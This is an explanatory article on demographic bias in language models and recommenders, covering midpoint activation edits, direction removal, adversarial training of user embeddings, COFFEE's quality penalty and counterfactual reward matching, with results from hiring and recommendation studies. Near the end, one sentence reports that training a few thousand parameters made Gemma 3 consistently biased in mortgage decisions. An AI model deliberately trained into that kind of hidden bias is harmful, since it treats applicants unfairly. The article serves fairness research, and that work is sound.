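| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Belonging to different groups added $3 to $14 to the difference, while discussing different topics added $173 to $184. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about job searches or tight budgets led to lower ones.

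Responses can still differ between groups because their members tend to choose different topics. Younger users discussed job searches more often and received slightly lower salary recommendations, which could happen without the model inferring anyone's age. But topic accounts for only part of the demographic pattern. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of the demographic variables fell by about 14% on average.

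A difference in recommendations can be unfair even if it comes from the topic of an earlier chat. The salary questions already specified the job, the location and the applicant's experience, so an earlier chat about luxury hotels gave no reason to recommend a higher salary. If the user had asked for a hotel, the same chat would have been useful evidence of what they wanted.

An instruction to give fair and unbiased advice reduced the number of significant differences between groups from 13 to 1 on political questions, but left it unchanged at 10 for benefits and 12 for salaries.

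For a question like the one about salaries, an operator can instead start a new conversation that contains only the question and the relevant facts, including any the user mentioned earlier, such as a qualification. Then the earlier topics can't affect the answer, whether or not the model could have inferred anything from them. This approach is much less useful for film recommendations, because the earlier conversation is often the best guide to the user's taste.

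## Editing activations or retraining when disabling is not enough

Sometimes the text that reveals a person's group is also text the model needs. An employer can delete the name from a résumé, but deleting the college also removes information about the applicant's education. A review generator can't discard the user embedding and still write personalized explanations. An operator who controls the model can leave such inputs in place and remove the attribute from the activations, or retrain the model so that the attribute has less effect on its output.

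### Moving an activation to the midpoint

The simplest edit assumes that the difference between two groups lies along a single direction. To find it, an engineer runs the model on example prompts about members of both groups and averages the activations for each group at a given layer. If the averages are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the direction *u* and the midpoint *b* are

$$u=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert},\qquad b=\tfrac12\left(\mu_A\cdot u+\mu_B\cdot u\right)$$

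The product $v\cdot u$ is the position of an activation *v* along that direction. The edit sets this position to *b* for everyone:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

The edit changes activations only along *u* and gives both groups the same average activation. LEACE also equalizes the averages but changes the activations less.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the groups' averages are (6, 8) and (3, 4). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at positions 10 and 5 along *u*, and the midpoint is 7.5. Now take one résumé under two names, one typical of each group:

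| | Name typical of group A | Name typical of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (10, 5) | (7, 1) |
| Position along *u* | 10 | 5 |
| After moving to the midpoint | (8.5, 3) | (8.5, 3) |
| After moving to zero | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |

Both edits make the two versions identical, but moving to zero puts them where neither group's activations usually lie. Replacing an attribute embedding with zeros has the same problem.

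The versions match exactly because the name shifted this activation by the average difference, (3, 4). If the first name had produced (10, 6), the midpoint edit would give (8.02, 3.36). The edited versions would still differ by a length of 0.6 at right angles to *u*, and later layers could use that difference. The edit also removes any other information that lies along *u*. If applicants from one group tended to write more formally in the example prompts, *u* would partly encode formality, and the edit would remove some of that too.

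With two attributes, an engineer can subtract a correction for each, but the result is exact only if the two directions are at right angles. Suppose the unit-length race and gender directions have a dot product of 0.2, and an activation lies 3 units from the gender midpoint. Correcting both at once leaves the activation 0.6 units from the race midpoint. Editing the plane that contains both directions avoids this error.

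### A test with realistic hiring prompts

In a hiring experiment published in June 2025, researchers gave language models résumés differing only in details that signaled the applicant's race and gender, such as the name. The models decided whom to interview, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction seemed to work with short prompts, where four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. When the researchers added the name, location and culture of a real company, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all models, differences in interview rates reached 12 points, always in favor of Black and female applicants.

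The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture and they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

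The researchers computed race and gender directions from a simple synthetic dataset and applied the midpoint edit to every token in every layer of the four open models. The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most cases and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when only a college affiliation suggested the applicant's race, even though the directions came from prompts that used names. Deletion would have required someone to recognize the college as a cue and remove it from the résumé.

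The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral and about 0.5 for Gemma 2. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model lost 1.1 points, and the 12-billion-parameter one lost 3.7, ending at 69.5%.

In early trials, zeroing the directions reduced bias in Mistral and Gemma 2 but severely damaged the Gemma 3 models. The researchers suggest this may be because Gemma 3's activations are unusually large. Large activations could have a midpoint far from zero, so zeroing would move the activations far from their normal range.

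The edit can also change how many people get an interview. With realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67.0% after it. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general, although the researchers attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one adds only 6 points to the average, less than half of the 13.5-point increase here. An employer would therefore have to check the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups.

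The prompts were still simpler than real hiring because they described the company at length but hardly mentioned the job. The models are also old, and the direction of bias has changed from one model to another. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models with more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White applicants by 2.12 points. An OpenAI model from 2024 favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no racial gap.

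*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women in a Japanese corporate setting even when the prompt told them to disregard names and gender. The midpoint edit is suited to cases where the favored group varies, because the engineer doesn't need to know which group a model favors. But the engineer has to recompute the directions for each model and check them with the operator's own prompts, because the way a model represents race can change with the prompt's format.

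### Where removing a direction falls short

Hiring decisions have a single yes-or-no outcome. Recommendations are harder to control, as Yan and colleagues found when they tried to remove one cue from conversations that contained cues to two attributes, such as race and gender. Their edit has no midpoint. It subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along the cue's direction:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot u)\,u$$

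Setting α = 1 reduces the component to zero. Yan and colleagues used values up to α = 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. They first made each attribute's direction independent of the other's, then applied the edit in two to six layers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B.

The tests covered three pairs of attributes in each model and removed each attribute in turn, which gives 18 settings. The share of recommended films associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven of them. In three of those seven, the share associated with the other attribute in the pair stayed about the same. The clearest success was in Mistral, where removing the gender direction reduced gender-associated films by 16.9 percentage points and changed race-associated films by only 0.4. In Qwen, the shares associated with race and age both fell, by 13.0 and 10.4 points.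 In Llama, removing the age direction didn't reduce age-associated films but reduced race-associated ones by 2.6 points.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Yan and colleagues reported whichever strength reduced the targeted content most. General ability declined modestly, with MMLU accuracy falling by at most 2.8 points at the highest strength and 0.6 points at α = 1. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could still detect the attribute after the edit, so a less stereotyped list of films doesn't show that the edit removed the information.

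Two of their other findings may explain the mixed results. When a conversation contained cues to two attributes, the recommendations changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes that each cue caused alone. For example, if each cue alone shifts the recommendations by 10 units and both together shift them by 13, even perfectly removing one cue reduces the shift by only 3. The cues' internal effects also differed greatly between conversations. The separate effects of two cues reconstructed their joint effect with a score of about 0.65 (where 1 is perfect) in the same conversation, but only about 0.10 when the separate effects came from a different one. A direction averaged over many conversations captures only the part of a cue's effect that those conversations share.

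An edit can also reduce bias on average while increasing it in particular cases. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any moment, which an engineer can switch off separately. The model had to assign a race to each of 41 occupations. Shan and Mueller measured bias as the distance between its answers and an even split among four races:

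$$\text{bias}=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Here *P(c)* is the share of answers that name race *c*, and *R(c)* is one quarter. Switching off the features that contributed most to the model's choice of race for people's names reduced this measure by 34% overall and the accuracy of recognizing race from names by 2%. But the effect depended on the occupation:

| Occupation | Change in race bias |
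|---|---|
| Sheriff | −1.45 |
| Engineer | −1.27 |
| Cashier | −1.09 |
| Carpenter | +0.26 |
| Sewer | +0.31 |
| Janitor | +0.36 |

An operator who looked only at the average would miss the increase for janitors. The results also depended on how the features were chosen. When the model had to name the education level each occupation requires, switching off the features with the most influence on its answers increased bias by 75.5%, because the model answered "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Switching off features chosen for their correlation with education levels reduced bias by about 31%.

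Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders but couldn't trace the racial difference in Gemma 3's activations to particular features, even though adding that difference to the activations could reverse mortgage decisions.

Newer methods can remove differences that don't lie along a straight line. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains models with penalties of different strengths for dependence on the attribute, then measures how well new classifiers can recover the attribute and still perform the intended task. A stronger penalty should hide more of the attribute but may lose useful information.

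### Training the attribute out of a user embedding

Editing activations adds a correction each time the model runs, without changing its weights, whereas retraining changes the weights or the user embeddings so that generation needs no correction. For a review generator, the user embedding is the obvious target because disabling the attribute input doesn't change it.

To train the attribute out of it, Wang and colleagues added a term to the generator's loss for the adversary, the classifier that guesses the attribute from the user embedding:

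$$L_{\text{all}}=L_{\text{gen}}+\lambda_D\log D(u,a)$$

The generator's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{gen}}$, measures how poorly it predicts users' reviews, and *D(u, a)* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct attribute *a*. The generator lowers the total loss by predicting reviews well and making the classifier fail, and the weight $\lambda_D$ sets how much the second goal counts. The classifier, a small two-layer network, trains to make *D* as large as possible.

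The generator and classifier have to be trained in turns. Against a fixed classifier, the generator could lower its loss more by making the classifier confidently wrong than by making it uncertain. The term log *D* is −0.69 when the classifier gives the correct gender a probability of 50%, and −2.30 when it gives 10%. But if a classifier is nearly always wrong about two genders, reversing its answers makes them nearly always right, so the gender information is still there. The classifier learns this reversal in its next turn. Wang and colleagues alternated one pass through the data for the generator with one for the classifier until the results stopped improving.

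This method needs attribute labels during training but not afterwards, so the finished generator can serve people whose gender is unknown. In the experiments above, however, the texts became less personal, and some information about the attribute usually remained.

### Training for equal quality

COFFEE aims at the quality of the text instead of the contents of the embedding. It adds a penalty for any difference in average quality between texts written with the user's real attribute *a* and texts written with a switched attribute *a′*:

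$$L=L_{\text{all}}+\lambda\,\bigl|E[Q(Y_a)]-E[Q(Y_{a'})]\bigr|$$

Wang and colleagues first train the generator with its separate attribute input and, on some datasets, the adversary. They then freeze the user, item and attribute embeddings and fine-tune the rest of the model with the penalty.

Ordinary gradient descent can't minimize the penalty directly. The generator picks discrete words, and *Q* only returns a score for the finished text, so there is no formula that says how a small change in a weight would change the score. Wang and colleagues use policy learning instead. The generator writes *N* texts under each attribute value, and each text receives a reward that depends on its quality:

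$$r(y)=\begin{cases}+\eta\,Q(y)/N & \text{if }y\text{ comes from the setting with lower average quality}\\-(1-\eta)\,Q(y)/N & \text{if }y\text{ comes from the other setting}\end{cases}$$

A text's advantage is its reward minus the average reward within its setting. Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the earlier example, Anna's explanations average 2 features under the female setting and 4 under the male one. Suppose the generator writes three texts under each setting and η is 0.6:

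| Setting | Features in the text | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Female | 2 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Female | 3 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Male | 3 | −0.40 | +0.13 |
| Male | 4 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Male | 5 | −0.67 | −0.13 |

The most detailed text becomes more likely under the female setting and less likely under the male one, so the averages move toward each other. The weight η controls which average moves more. At η = 1 only the lower average would rise, and at η = 0 only the higher one would fall. Without this weight, training could lower the penalty by making explanations poor for everyone. Wang and colleagues set η to 0.5 or 0.6. PETER's average coverage rose slightly on all three datasets after training on coverage.

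The weight λ sets how much fairness counts relative to predicting the reviews, and Wang and colleagues chose values between 0.1 and 0.3. In a separate test, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the counterfactual gap by about 77% and BERTScore by about 3%. The starting values in that test don't match their main results for the same dataset, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The rewards depend only on quality, so the penalty affects nothing else. If the female setting produces four features about a film's script and the male setting four about its special effects, the averages are equal and no text receives a reward or a penalty, so the texts can go on discussing different things. The user embeddings are frozen, so they contain as much information about gender after fine-tuning as before. A probe on them would show no improvement, even if every user's explanations had become equally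 detailed.

However, the method enforces fairness only in what *Q* measures. An explanation written for women could be more condescending than one for men and still mention as many features. To check whether people noticed an improvement, Wang and colleagues collected 150 questionnaires for each model, asking evaluators to compare explanations written for a real user and for the same user with a different gender. On a five-point scale, the average difference in helpfulness was 0.89 for the original model and 0.58 for COFFEE, while average helpfulness was almost the same. Some difference would remain even with a perfectly fair generator, because each evaluator compared only two texts.

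### The same idea in large language models

A text with four features gets a feature coverage score of 4 whether the user is a man or a woman. But developers often train large language models with a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score answers, and its scores may depend on who is asking. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that a public reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a White or male person.

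A four-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt. The model's answers became more helpful, but their quality differed more between demographic groups. GRPO can't correct this by itself because it never compares answers to a prompt about a woman with answers to the same prompt about a man.

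Demir and colleagues added such a comparison. Let *x* and *x′* be two prompts that differ only in race or gender, *y* and *y′* the model's answers to them, and *r* the reward model's score. A direct counterpart of COFFEE's penalty would equalize the average of *r(x, y)* with the average of *r(x′, y′)*. But reward models learn only to rank answers to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale. The best-performing version therefore rewrites each answer for the other person, for instance by changing "she" to "he", and compares the answers under one prompt at a time. With τ for the rewriting, the penalty is

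$$\tfrac12\bigl(E[r(x,y)]-E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\bigr)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(E[r(x',y')]-E[r(x',\tau(y))]\bigr)^2$$

Any bonus that the reward model gives to all answers about a man now cancels out. Squaring also makes the correction weaken as the gap closes, whereas COFFEE's absolute value corrects a tiny gap as strongly as a large one. With only a few sampled texts, chance can determine the apparent direction of a tiny gap.

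Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labeled each pair by whether race or gender should affect the answer. They applied the penalty only where it shouldn't. In a further test that mixed all the prompts, this preserved the quality of answers where demographic information mattered.

They also tried to make the model's next-word probabilities the same under both prompts. That version did well on multiple-choice tests of fairness, but its longer answers diverged between the two prompts and included unnecessary demographic phrases. When other language models judged free-form answers, comparing rewards after rewriting gave the best results. The remaining failures were mostly unrequested remarks about the person's identity.

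The methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it. The comparison with the starting model is a little unfair, since Demir and colleagues had first trained that model on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, and it treated groups alike partly because it wasn't very helpful to anyone. The experiment also covered only one small model, two races and two genders.

Later training can undo any of these improvements. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma 3 consistently biased in mortgage decisions by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer.

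### Choosing a remedy

The operator's access to the model often determines the choice. Someone who uses a commercial model through its public interface can change the prompt but not the activations or weights. An operator with an open model can edit activations without training anything, so it is reasonable to test the midpoint edit before retraining. Retraining makes more sense for a company that runs its own review generator, because it already has the training data and user embeddings, though it would still need attribute labels for enough users.

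The operator also has to decide which differences should stay. Suppressing age cues, for example, could remove suitable recommendations for children. A film service could leave age active when it selects films and remove it when it judges refund requests. Likewise, gender may need to stay active for medical questions and French grammar. An edit applied to every layer for every task doesn't separate these uses from the others, so the operator would have to switch it on only for tasks where the attribute is irrelevant.

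| Where the attribute gets through | Remedy | What the operator needs | Cost or risk | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own token or embedding | Mask the token in every layer, or use the mean embedding | Access to the model's code and weights | Some loss of text quality; proxies remain | Grammatical agreement in translation |
| A stated identity in the prompt | Delete the phrase | Control of the prompt | Other cues remain; a relevant phrase may disappear | Gender in a question about pregnancy |
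| Topics from an earlier conversation | Start a new conversation with only the relevant facts | Control of the prompt | Loss of useful context | Tastes the user has described |
| A cue in text the model needs, such as a college | Move activations to the midpoint | Access to activations; example prompts for both groups | Up to 3.7 points on MMLU in one test; overall decisions may shift | The qualification itself |
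| The user embedding | Adversarial training | Training data with attribute labels | Less personal text; some leakage usually remains | Tastes that are more common in one group |
| Text quality that changes with the attribute input | COFFEE's penalty | Training access, attribute labels and a quality measure | Several sampled texts per example; unmeasured qualities stay unprotected | Different topics covered equally well |
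| Answers that get better or worse with the identity in the prompt | Match rewards across paired prompts | Training access, a reward model and labeled pairs | Slows the growth of bias without stopping it | Answers that should depend on identity |
| Age cues in a conversation | Remove the age direction only for tasks where age is irrelevant | Access to activations and a rule for each task | Other attributes may change too | Suitable recommendations for children |
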